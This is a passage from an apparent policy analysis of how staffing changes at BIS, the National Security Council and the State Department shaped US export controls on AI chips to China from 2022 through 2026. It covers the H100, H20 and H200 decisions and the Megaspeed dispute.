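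The study measures what causes turnover and doesn't directly measure how turnover affects an agency's decisions. It makes one part of the reverse-causation hypothesis more believable, since disagreement with a president can precede departures. But four transitions are a small sample, and another study found evidence to the contrary. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, combined federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. Both results could be right if only a small group of senior officials react.

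A small group matters more in an office the size of BIS, where a few senior people may hold much of the knowledge about chips. Applying the estimate to BIS would require knowing whether it counts as an agency at odds with the president. The study sorts agencies as liberal or conservative, and chip controls don't fit that scale well because politicians in both parties have supported restricting China's access. BIS specialists could strongly oppose a president's decision to sell more chips while agreeing with the president about most other things. The data also leave out defense agencies, so they cannot show how the Pentagon's license reviewers respond.

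### Empty posts at the top

A leadership post can be vacant for years without much turnover. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, count a post as vacant whenever nobody confirmed by the Senate holds it, even if an acting official does the job. By that measure, the top post at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was vacant for the whole first Trump administration, although one person led the agency throughout. Four people served as Secretary of Veterans Affairs in the same period, but that post was vacant for only about four months.

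Piper and Lewis combined data on vacancies in that administration with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. Agencies whose top post had been vacant for three or four years scored about one standard deviation lower than those that consistently had confirmed leaders. Piper and Lewis think the most likely reasons are that acting leaders plan for the short term, morale falls, and outside groups invest less in working with the agency.

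The difference is large, but the survey covers a single point in time, and presidents may leave posts empty at agencies they already neglect. Piper and Lewis tried to check the direction of the effect and control for other explanations, which a single survey can do only imperfectly. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2026) uses better performance ratings, from executives who work closely with the agencies they assess. It again finds a robust correlation between vacancies and lower performance, though the ratings don't show why the posts were empty.

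Earlier research that Piper and Lewis cite also supports leaving career officials in charge. It found that programs under career managers performed better than comparable ones under political appointees. An experienced acting head of BIS might run licensing well and still have trouble defending a decision against the White House or another department. The survey result would apply to BIS only if confirmed leaders win more of these disputes than acting ones do.

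### How to recognize these effects at BIS

Patent examiners and drug reviewers each deal with one applicant and apply a mainly technical standard, such as whether an invention is new and not obvious or whether a medicine is safe and effective. A BIS officer must understand the chip and the buyer, and also deal with three other departments and with American diplomacy, which can change while an application is pending. A trade negotiation could delay a license or produce a sudden approval with no change in staffing.

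The studies give reason to look for both slower decisions and different kinds of decisions. Delays to routine applications for many products and countries would point to a shortage of licensing officers. If delays occur only for countries in a dispute with Washington, policy is the more likely cause.

Understaffing could change the decisions themselves. Departments might object to fewer applications, or approvals might carry less carefully written conditions. A change in policy could have the same effects, so distinguishing the two requires checking whether objections fell most in the departments that lost the most reviewers, and whether they fell in ordinary cases as well as politically important ones. Waiting times alone can mislead. Fewer objections mean fewer cases for the Operating Committee and the appeals boards, so an office's average decision could become faster even as it lost much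 of its ability to review applications.

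## Interview-based accounts of how the 2022 and 2023 chip rules were written

Interviews with people who worked on the chip rules are more direct evidence of how the decisions were made than any study of patent examiners or drug reviewers. Two reporters at The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations for a September 2025 article. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on China policy as a whole, draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. A few senior people have also spoken on the record. These accounts broadly agree that a small group of specialists at the White House drove the 2022 rule. It is much less clear whether a similar rule would have emerged without that group.

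### From think tanks to the White House

The specialists built on the first Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese technology company Huawei. The administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but many suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei so that Commerce could stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling to the company. The administration also put China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines.

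Around the same time, analysts at two institutions were proposing wider controls. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny then led, and wrote reports there urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI's implications for national security, recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that the analysts had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Huawei measures had shown the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

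By 2021 all five were working in the Biden administration. Matheny held a joint post at the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and McGuire joined the same team. Not all of them were outsiders displacing career staff. McGuire was a State Department civil servant for a decade, including the time at the NSC, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and had been on loan from State while working for the commission.

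Most of the group had learned about chips before they had any power over chip policy. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials develop expertise because they expect to stay in government and have influence. The chip specialists show that a government can also gain expertise quickly by hiring people who acquired it elsewhere. It can presumably lose them quickly too, since they have other job options.

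The administration may have hired the specialists for their views, so their arrival does not prove that staff changed the policy. The Wire China reports that they were told during Biden's transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, already thought technology would be central to national security. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, a podcast interview, he describes creating the technology directorate "from whole cloth". Leaders first decided what they wanted and then found people to do it, which resembles the reverse-causation hypothesis except that the office grew. But the leaders seem to have started with a general aim and a focus on equipment. The specialists had to work out which products to restrict, for whom and under what legal authority, and their plan came to include AI chips as well.

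### How the October 2022 rule came together

McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff studied which parts of the supply chain the United States could cut off. They worked with the Pentagon and the White House science office, and had informal contacts at leading AI companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment report, the team assumed that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later and speed mattered. A committee of cabinet-level officials approved an internal technology strategy by the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year.

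An anecdote from The Wire China supports that date. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The administration used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022, eight months before using it in the chip controls on China.

Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022. This fits the timeline BIS officials gave GAO, in which they began work on the rule shortly after receiving information from the NSC. GAO interviewed different people, and did so before the second Trump administration made the history of the controls a political issue, so the agreement on dates is good evidence that the idea came to BIS from the White House.

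The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. Chivvis and Hsia put the NSC, the Pentagon, State and Energy on one side, and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and Treasury on the other. Treasury was the most outspoken. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They thought that China's dependence on American technology would give Washington leverage in later negotiations, and that cutting China off would push it to build its own industry sooner. Supporters of the controls replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so the dependence would not last. They also relied on research from CSET and the commission, which found that China would struggle to make advanced chips without foreign equipment.

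Biden sided with the NSC, but the argument delayed the decision and led to a more cautious rollout. Officials also decided to update the controls about once a year as chips improved, which committed BIS to repeating difficult technical work each time.

Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official was among the most admiring, saying Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". This is stronger evidence than praise from NSC colleagues because Commerce was on the other side of the argument.

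The NSC could not issue a rule, and its main contribution seems to have been persistence. Sullivan recalled staff who would bang on the door to insist on progress on long-term projects such as chip controls, even during the wars and emergencies of those years. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra similarly argues that trade and diplomatic interests always have advocates in the government, so someone needs to think full-time about technological competition. This is Allison's bargaining model as described by a participant. It suggests that a new office can change policy by keeping an issue on the agenda, even if its staff know no more than people elsewhere in the government.

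The people who wrote the legal text hardly appear in these accounts. In ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), lawyers joked that they finally understood why BIS's regulatory team had been so hard to reach for two weeks. It is only a passing remark, but it suggests that one large rule could take up most of the team's time. The accounts also include little about the Energy Department's semiconductor experts, whom BIS consulted, according to GAO. A history based only on interviews would probably give the White House too much credit for the technical work.

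### Other reasons for the rule and its timing

In early 2022 Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip at the time. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it and while China's own chipmaking was still limited. Nvidia's schedule did not depend on who worked at the NSC, but someone in the government had to know about it and understand why it mattered.

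The administration had also hoped that Japan and the Netherlands would join the controls from the start, but talks with both were going slowly, and it eventually acted alone. Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, said that month that the government had the rule ready and "decided to execute it". Both countries had agreed to follow by the end of January 2023.

A crisis over Taiwan began when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island on August 2, 2022, and China responded with a week of military exercises, including missile launches. On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The news came out on September 1, and this partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion before the full rule appeared on October 7, according to CSIS's October analysis, *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

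A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, and someone told Chivvis and Hsia that it "enabled us to pull the trigger". The two sources may be the same person. The Wire China's source denied that the controls were a direct response to the exercises. Officials would have had reason to deny this even if it were true, since they had justified the controls as a way to slow China's military modernization. But the dates support the denial. By August the plan was more than seven months old, Biden had approved it, and BIS was already working on the text. The crisis could have brought the rule forward by a few weeks or months, but it cannot explain why the rule existed or what it restricted.

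The United States would probably have tightened its controls in some way even without these people. It could use the Huawei measures as a model, both parties in Congress wanted a tougher policy, and the first Trump administration had already targeted chipmaking equipment. Restricting AI chips for every buyer in China was less predictable. The rule came out almost two months before ChatGPT made the potential of AI obvious to most of Washington. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language models were a big focus, but that in 2022 people found it easier to understand that the same chips could help model nuclear weapons. Officials with a different background might have relied only on the weapons argument and written a narrower rule aimed at military supercomputers.

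Former officials recall President Biden asking for controls that were "surgical", but four people also said that he told the team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Staff who receive both instructions have a lot of freedom to decide what the president wants. The interviews therefore support the claim that the specialists probably had more influence over what the rule covered than over whether there would be one.

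### The 2023 revision

The White House had specialists, but the 2022 rule still contained a serious mistake, a data-speed test that Nvidia got around with the A800 and H800. Officials chose the test because fast connections let many chips work together in a data center, as Fortune (2023) explained. Sullivan later told ChinaTalk that the test "didn't make sense" and that the administration was learning as it went. His admission deserves more trust than a claim of credit would, because he had nothing obvious to gain from it.

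It is unclear why the experts missed the problem. They may have overestimated how much the slower connections would matter, or accepted a weaker test to satisfy Commerce and Treasury. Thea Kendler, who ran Export Administration at the time, said officials did their best with the information they had, but that the information kept changing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that BIS came to realize it had relied too heavily on individual chip specifications. The revised rule of October 2023 blocked both chips.

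Huawei also increased the pressure on the administration in September 2023, when it released a phone containing a more advanced chip than the 2022 controls were supposed to let China make. But four former officials told The Wire China that the departments had by then spent months debating how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell, so the phone cannot have been the origin of the rule that came out weeks later.

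In that debate, Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, reportedly proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three agencies and the White House rejected the idea. Raimondo supported other parts of the revision, including its extension to overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

If this account is right, Commerce had the legal power to write the rule but could not choose its most important number. It would also be a rare case in which the strength of other offices affected the content of a chip rule. With fewer experts at Defense, Energy and State, or a weaker NSC staff, Commerce might have prevailed under the same president. However, the White House's opposition alone might have been enough, in which case the other departments' objections and staffing made no difference.

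The evidence for the story is thin. It comes from one unnamed person, whose department the article does not identify, and Raimondo did not respond to the reporters. There are also no performance figures for the proposed chip. A chip can match the A800 in arithmetic but exchange data much more slowly, so "basically equivalent" could mean anything from a minor concession to leaving the loophole open.

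In December 2023, about six weeks after the new rule came out, Raimondo took a hard line in public on chips that companies redesign to get around a limit, saying "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). This may not reflect her private position, since cabinet members often defend decisions they argued against in private. Chivvis and Hsia also say that Raimondo leaned toward Treasury's view of export controls, but they cite one former White House official and the Wire China article itself, so their account adds little independent support.

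### How far to trust the interviews

Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees' descriptions may include some "self-aggrandizements". The risk is high because the best-known witnesses helped create the policy. They also spoke in 2025, after a new administration had loosened some of the controls and closed the NSC technology directorate, so they had reason to portray the old process as expert and orderly. Chhabra had by then joined Anthropic, an AI company that publicly supports chip controls.

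Some of what they said is evidence against this. Chhabra credited Matt Pottinger, who worked on China policy in the first Trump administration, with starting the effort in 2018 and 2019, and agreed that the Biden team could have done more, faster. Missing interviewees are harder to correct for. The Carnegie Endowment report's account of the 2021–22 debate over chip controls relies on four anonymous interviewees, three from the White House and one from Treasury. None came from Commerce, so the report's description of Commerce's position comes from other parts of the government, including the one that defeated it.

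The two main accounts are also not fully independent, since Sullivan spoke to both teams and the later account cites the earlier one. Where they differ, at least one must be wrong or badly incomplete. Chivvis and Hsia write that makers of chipmaking equipment generally supported the restrictions more than chip companies did, because the equipment makers sold less to China. The Wire China describes the three largest American equipment makers complaining that the restrictions are hurting them and flooding Congress and federal agencies with letters. One person familiar with their lobbying says that they cooperated just enough to keep the rules narrow and continued to do "a ton of business in China". This limited cooperation could explain why some officials remember them as supportive.

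Interviews can't show what a different staff would have done. The closest comparison is the first Trump administration, which had the same legal powers and was also worried about Chinese technology, but did not impose general controls on AI chips. But it left office before anyone had built a chip like the H100, so timing could explain the difference.

Documents would be better evidence of the White House specialists' influence than interviews, but most of the relevant records are still closed to the public. The specialists would look less important if a draft from BIS or the Pentagon already contained the main restrictions before Chhabra's team got involved. The case for their influence would be much stronger if the restrictions first appeared in CSET's papers and then in NSC memos, and BIS added them later.

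### Older histories of departmental rivalry

Historians of earlier export controls have had more documents to work with. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is about CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc. Mastanduno argues that CoCom depended on American leadership, and that quarrels among Commerce, Defense and State often weakened it. Allies were less willing to give up sales when Washington seemed unable to follow a consistent policy. By this argument, an NSC office that can settle disputes between departments also makes the United States more persuasive abroad.

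Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) covers export controls on China from 1979 onward, using 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables. Meijer describes one coalition that wanted to protect America's military lead by restricting exports, and another that wanted the country to "run faster" by letting companies sell abroad and use the income to develop better technology. The coalitions cut across departments. In the 1990s, senior Pentagon officials supported looser controls on computers because they thought the military needed a healthy commercial industry.

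The 2022 dispute between Commerce and the Pentagon was part of an old rivalry, but the departments have not always taken the same sides. Extra license reviewers at the Defense Department would have pushed policy one way in 2022 and perhaps the opposite way in 1995. Predicting the effect of adding or losing staff requires knowing what an office's leaders believe as well as how many people work there.

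CoCom also shows how ambitious rules can overload the people who enforce them. Chhabra pointed to CoCom as a precedent for keeping the largest possible lead over a rival, rather than staying a fixed number of generations ahead. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged countries to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. A capable White House staff could cause a similar problem by designing controls faster than BIS can hire people to handle the licensing and enforcement.

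## Before and after the 2025 cuts at the White House and State Department

In 2025 the Trump administration closed the White House office that had driven the 2022 chip rule and a State Department office that coordinated policy on the same technologies. BIS kept its legal powers, but the new president wanted different things from export controls, so comparing chip decisions before and after the closures would not by itself show what the two offices had contributed. There are only a few big decisions to compare, so the best approach is to look at how officials made each one and ask whether missing staff or changed aims explains it better.

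### The cuts, month by month

On January 22, 2025, the third day of the new administration, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the NSC to leave. Curlee (2026), who ran the NSC's intelligence directorate at the time, describes the day in *The Purge*. Officials on loan usually stay for weeks or months after a new president takes office, and in 2017 Trump kept about 50 people from the Obama staff.

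In early April Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. Trump had appointed Feith only months before. Curlee, who lost a White House job in the same round of firings and so is not a neutral witness, writes that Loomer brought a list of supposed enemies within the administration.

Trump removed National Security Advisor Mike Waltz on May 1, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over the post while still running the State Department. On May 23 the White House dismissed dozens more National Security Council staff and gave them half an hour to leave, according to NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*. Axios' *Scoop* put the staff at 350 before this cut and reported a plan to reduce it to about half. The administration later closed the council's technology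 directorate and replaced it with a team working on supply-chain security, according to The Wire China.

The State Department shut its own technology office in July. The office, led by a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. The department fired the office's career officials and reassigned its foreign service officers. A former State official told The Wire China that "even the political appointees were apoplectic".

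The closure was part of a reorganization in which more than 1,300 people lost their jobs, including the department's top experts on the South China Sea. Michigan Public's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025) quotes one of these experts saying that nobody prepared to hand over the office's work, although State had told Congress in May that it planned the closure. State replied that other offices would take on the critical functions. The office managed relations with Southeast Asian governments but did not handle chips. In November 2026, BIS added license requirements for five countries because of the risk of diversion, and four of them are in Southeast Asia.

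### The H20 and the chip design software

In the month Feith lost his job, the administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell a similar chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. BIS began issuing licenses before officials had written the payment into any rule. Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors that the company could therefore ship some chips without paying.

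A Trump administration official told The Wire China that the outcome was stricter than it looked, because the H20 had needed no license before April. Former Biden officials say they would eventually have banned the chip. The formal rules are stricter, as the official said, but a license requirement restricts little if the government has already agreed to grant the licenses.

In May 2025 the administration also restricted sales of chip-design software to China, in retaliation for China's suspension of exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It lifted the restrictions in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some of those exports. According to The Wire China, BIS staff did not help draft the software controls, and the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

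### The H200 and State's part in the review

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. BIS made this a formal rule on January 13, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions for exporters listed in TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026) are independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and proof that American customers would still have enough chips.

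Commerce had already asked State, Defense and Energy in December for their views on license applications. An administration official promised a thorough review and "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. In early February the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis but that State wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Reuters repeated the report in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* but could not verify it.

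If the story is right, State held out for stricter terms about seven months after closing its technology envoy's office. Under Allison's bargaining model, a weakened department should lose influence. Perhaps State's license reviewers worked in a different office and kept their jobs, or perhaps Rubio, who ran both State and the NSC, could hold up a license without much staff support. The review also seems to have run well past the 30-day limit, after which silence counts as consent. Either the clock had stopped or nobody senior wanted to enforce the deadline against State.

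By mid-May the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but none had received any chips. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes this partly to security concerns in Beijing. Shipment counts would therefore be a poor measure of how quickly American officials worked.

### The case for a small NSC staff

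Robert O'Brien, the last national security advisor of Trump's first term, argued in a May 2025 article that the NSC could manage with 60 policy staff, the number he says President Eisenhower had. He thought the staff was too big and included too many "holdovers" from earlier administrations trying to direct policy. An official who lost their job that month told NPR that O'Brien's article had helped prompt the cuts. Another source told NPR that the aim was to end duplication by returning work to the departments.

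One White House official was blunter, calling the NSC "the ultimate Deep State", meaning that its career staff resisted the elected president. Others complained that ideas had to climb through four levels of committees. They preferred how Trump had handled sanctions on Syria that month, when he announced that the sanctions should end and the cabinet secretaries told their deputies to end them. The State Department defended its reorganization in similar terms, telling The Wire China that it had "streamlined decision-making" without harming core capabilities.

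Complaints about a large NSC staff are much older than this administration. Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, both defense secretaries under President Obama, accused the NSC of micromanaging the departments. Congress capped the NSC's professional staff at 200 in a defense law for fiscal year 2017. Under Biden, some officials at State and the Pentagon privately complained that the NSC dominated foreign policy, according to Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026).

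Curlee gives these figures for the policy staff:

| Period | NSC policy staff |
|---|---|
| Clinton | about 100 |
| George W. Bush, after September 2001 | about 204 |
| Obama, at the peak | 222 |
| Trump, after O'Brien's first-term cuts | about 119 |
| Biden, end of term | 186 |
| Trump, June 2025 | fewer than 50 |

Axios's figure of 350 presumably includes support staff, since it is nearly twice Curlee's total for the end of Biden's term. NPR's source expected the May cuts to leave the NSC about as large as at the end of Trump's first term, when O'Brien says it had about 110 people. Curlee's figure for June 2025 is less than half of that and below O'Brien's target of 60. The difference may again come from who counts as policy staff, but O'Brien's proposal does not necessarily justify what the administration did.

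The first term provides some support for O'Brien's argument. In 2020, with an NSC policy staff of a little over 100, the administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, which was about as complicated as export controls had ever been. An NSC of that size can evidently support ambitious controls if other departments have the necessary experts.

### Dean Ball on the NSC and the science office

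Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until August 2025. In the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball defends small staffs in more detail. The office had 25 or 30 people when Ball left, compared with around 150 under Biden by former staff members' estimates, and Ball argues that the smaller staff got considerably more done. Ball says that if the office had a ten-person biotechnology team and a ten-person biosecurity team, the two would spend much of their time fighting over which issues belonged to whom.

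The Action Plan is reasonable evidence that a few people can write a strategy quickly. Ball had most of it drafted by late April 2025, three months into the administration. Carrying out a strategy takes more people, and Ball expected the science office to need more staff to do so.

Ball also says the NSC cuts gave the science office more influence inside the White House but perhaps less outside it. The office has no formal authority and had traditionally been the NSC's "little brother" on technology. After the May reorganization, it inherited technology work that the two had shared, and anything related to AI went to Ball by default. But even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist the president's senior aides when they all agree, and without the NSC taking part, the science office had less weight against the departments.

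Commerce writes the chip rules, so weakening the NSC should have strengthened the Commerce secretary. Ball says this was intended. The Biden White House had heavily influenced the chip rules, but under Trump, Ball says, the attitude was, "That's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it." But if The Wire China is right about the chip design software, leaving a rule to Commerce could mean that the secretary and a few aides decide it without the bureau's experts.

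The interviewer said that relying on cabinet secretaries can also create bottlenecks. Lutnick was reportedly approving every Commerce contract above $100,000 personally, and more than 200 contracts were waiting at the department's weather and ocean agency. Ball agreed that such bottlenecks are very likely when a micromanager runs a department under this system.

### Curlee's case against the cuts

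Curlee argues that the NSC staff's most important job is to make departments with different interests settle their disagreements, or present them clearly, before a question reaches the president, and that people who think of the staff as a policy shop misunderstand it. If nobody does this job, each department follows its own preferences and the president sees fewer options. Curlee estimates that staff need 12 to 18 months in the job to learn to do it well, and the people dismissed in 2025 left without briefing anyone.

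Early in 2025, the new senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart regular committee meetings among the departments. The White House chief of staff suspended them, and nobody could resume them without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Curlee wrote in July 2026 that regular meetings at the assistant-secretary level had never resumed.

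None of Curlee's main examples concerns chips. They include tariffs on allies, the capture of Venezuela's president and the war with Iran. The Iran example is also weaker than it first appears. Curlee blames poor coordination for the failure to plan for Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but also reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about a closure. A larger NSC staff could have turned that warning into a plan, but Trump could still have ignored it.

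Former export-control officials make a similar argument about technical knowledge. One compared the situation to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the NSC staff's role as a balanced adviser was "either inoperative or, at best, really starved". Many of these critics helped build the earlier policy, so they may mistake its abandonment for incompetence.

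### Lost capacity or changed aims

Trump may not have shrunk the NSC because of its chip policy. The January dismissals covered career staff on every subject, and Curlee traces Trump's distrust of them to the first impeachment, which began with disclosures by career officials about Ukraine. Feith's dismissal also seems to have been about loyalty. The cuts could therefore have harmed export controls as a side effect, rather than resulting from a decision about chip policy that had already been made.

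That makes the cuts look a little more accidental than the reverse-causation hypothesis suggests, but Trump still kept or built staff for the things he cared about. The homeland security and counterterrorism offices grew while the rest of the NSC shrank, and a supply-chain team replaced the technology directorate.

Trump's way of working could also explain both the cuts and the decisions. A president who prefers to decide with a few trusted people will want a small staff and be inclined to make deals directly with companies. Geo News reports that most of the NSC staff who remained after the 2025 cuts had no part in key decisions. Restoring the technology directorate would have changed little if Trump had ignored it too.

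The reversals are mostly consistent with a change in aims. The administration imposed the software controls to pressure China and lifted them when China gave way, presumably as planned. Matt Axelrod, who ran Export Enforcement under Biden, said the United States had always denied using export controls as economic leverage. Using them that way may be unwise, but it is not evidence of understaffing.

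The H20 reversal is harder to interpret. Some officials told The Wire China that it happened because an "internal vacuum" had left policy to the president's whim, not because of a considered change of strategy. Another former official said the administration would not do much on export controls until it had finished most of its trade agenda. The H20 requirement and the software controls came after the first two rounds of NSC dismissals, so losing staff did not immediately soften policy on China.

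The pace of the decisions is more consistent with lost capacity. Trump and a few advisers could announce a policy quickly, but the rest of the government was slow to carry it out. After Trump agreed to H20 sales, delays at Commerce held up hundreds of thousands of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* reported that licensing bottlenecks, staff departures at BIS and "a lack of policy direction" threatened Trump's goal of selling more chips worldwide. Trump probably did not want these problems, since they worked against his own goal. The departures and bottlenecks were at BIS, but the NSC staff would normally help provide policy direction.

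Slow progress on new restrictions is weaker evidence. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for controls on components of chipmaking equipment, and a former Commerce official complained in September that many of the administration's major proposals had not materialized. Several people who had worked in the Trump administration blamed the lack of progress mainly on the loss of experts. But the administration was also negotiating with China, which gave it a reason to hold such measures back.

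The drafting mistakes do not closely track the size of the staff. Officials seem to have been rushing when they failed to put the 15% payment in writing. A legal adviser might have asked whether the payment was lawful, since the 2018 export-control act bars fees for license applications, but the White House had folded the NSC's own legal adviser into the counsel's office in May 2025. The H200 decision was more orderly, with a formal rule and detailed conditions five weeks after Trump's announcement, even though there is no sign that the NSC staff had recovered by then. Officials may have learned from their handling of the H20.

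In another possible mistake, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a license for 18 months, ending in May 2026, according to Tech Times. Administration officials dispute that this gap existed. If it did last 18 months, it opened around the end of 2024, before any of the cuts.

### Access for company executives

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt directly with Trump on the H20. At a press conference in August 2025, Trump called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that his wording resembled Nvidia's private talking points. Trump also said he might allow a version of Nvidia's next-generation B300 chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50%. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even at half its performance, the B300 would beat the H100, which the United States had banned from China since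 2022.

Executives also had access to the Biden White House, and Jake Sullivan spoke with the heads of many companies after the 2022 rule. The difference is that Sullivan had specialists who could check their claims. Trump's remark about the B300 sounds like the kind of mistake a technology directorate exists to prevent, because a 50% cut seems severe to anyone who does not know how powerful the chip is.

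But the mistake did not become policy. The January 2026 rule covered the H200 and similar chips, and in November the United States still banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Someone may have explained the numbers to Trump, or the talks with China may have taken a different turn, but Nvidia did not get everything it wanted even after the NSC lost its specialists.

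### An argument that nobody settled

The best evidence for Curlee's view is a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". He added, "Commerce BIS has the pen" (Mollman 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Two days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) had reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room.

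Bessent's explanation is incomplete. The other departments on the Entity List committee can outvote Commerce, but State and Defense are only two of its four regular members, and Treasury does not always have a vote. It is not publicly known whether the committee voted on Megaspeed or how Energy would have voted.

In earlier administrations, the deputies committee, which a deputy national security adviser chairs, would have been an obvious place to settle this. When the White House cut the NSC in May 2025, an official told Axios that such committees were unnecessary because Trump's cabinet members did not fight turf wars. The official said that Rubio, Bessent and two others "know each other and like each other", but did not mention Lutnick. State wanted Megaspeed listed, and Rubio was both secretary of state and national security adviser, yet Commerce still held out.

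Changed aims could also explain part of this dispute. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow-up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." If Trump had not decided how hard to press China, Lutnick could wait. An effective NSC staff could have put the question to Trump months earlier but could not have forced him to decide.

### Who led chip policy in late 2026

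In 2025 the main figures were Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI. By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back from daily work. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, announced he would leave at the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put Lutnick first on its list of the people running AI policy "for now".

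By November, senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, according to a Reuters report that Mollman cites. The rule restricting remote use of chips came out on November 15, and BIS said Treasury and the NSC had drafted it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. Hours after the White House ordered the crackdown, Trump told reporters, "I'll make a decision." Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, conclude that the power struggle between Bessent and Lutnick remained unresolved.

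Nobody clearly led chip policy. Lutnick had the legal authority, Bessent and the NSC had just written the most important rule of the year, and Trump could overrule any of them.

The NSC's part in the rule suggests that it had regained some influence. Michael Needham, one of Rubio's most trusted aides, had become a deputy national security adviser in late May 2026, and Geo News reported at the time that Rubio's team seemed to be taking a more active role. On September 22, Trump made Rubio the permanent national security adviser, according to *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026). But senior staff were still leaving. Robert Gabriel, one of the two deputies appointed in May 2025, left a year later, and in August *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) reported that the other, Andy Baker, would leave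 soon.

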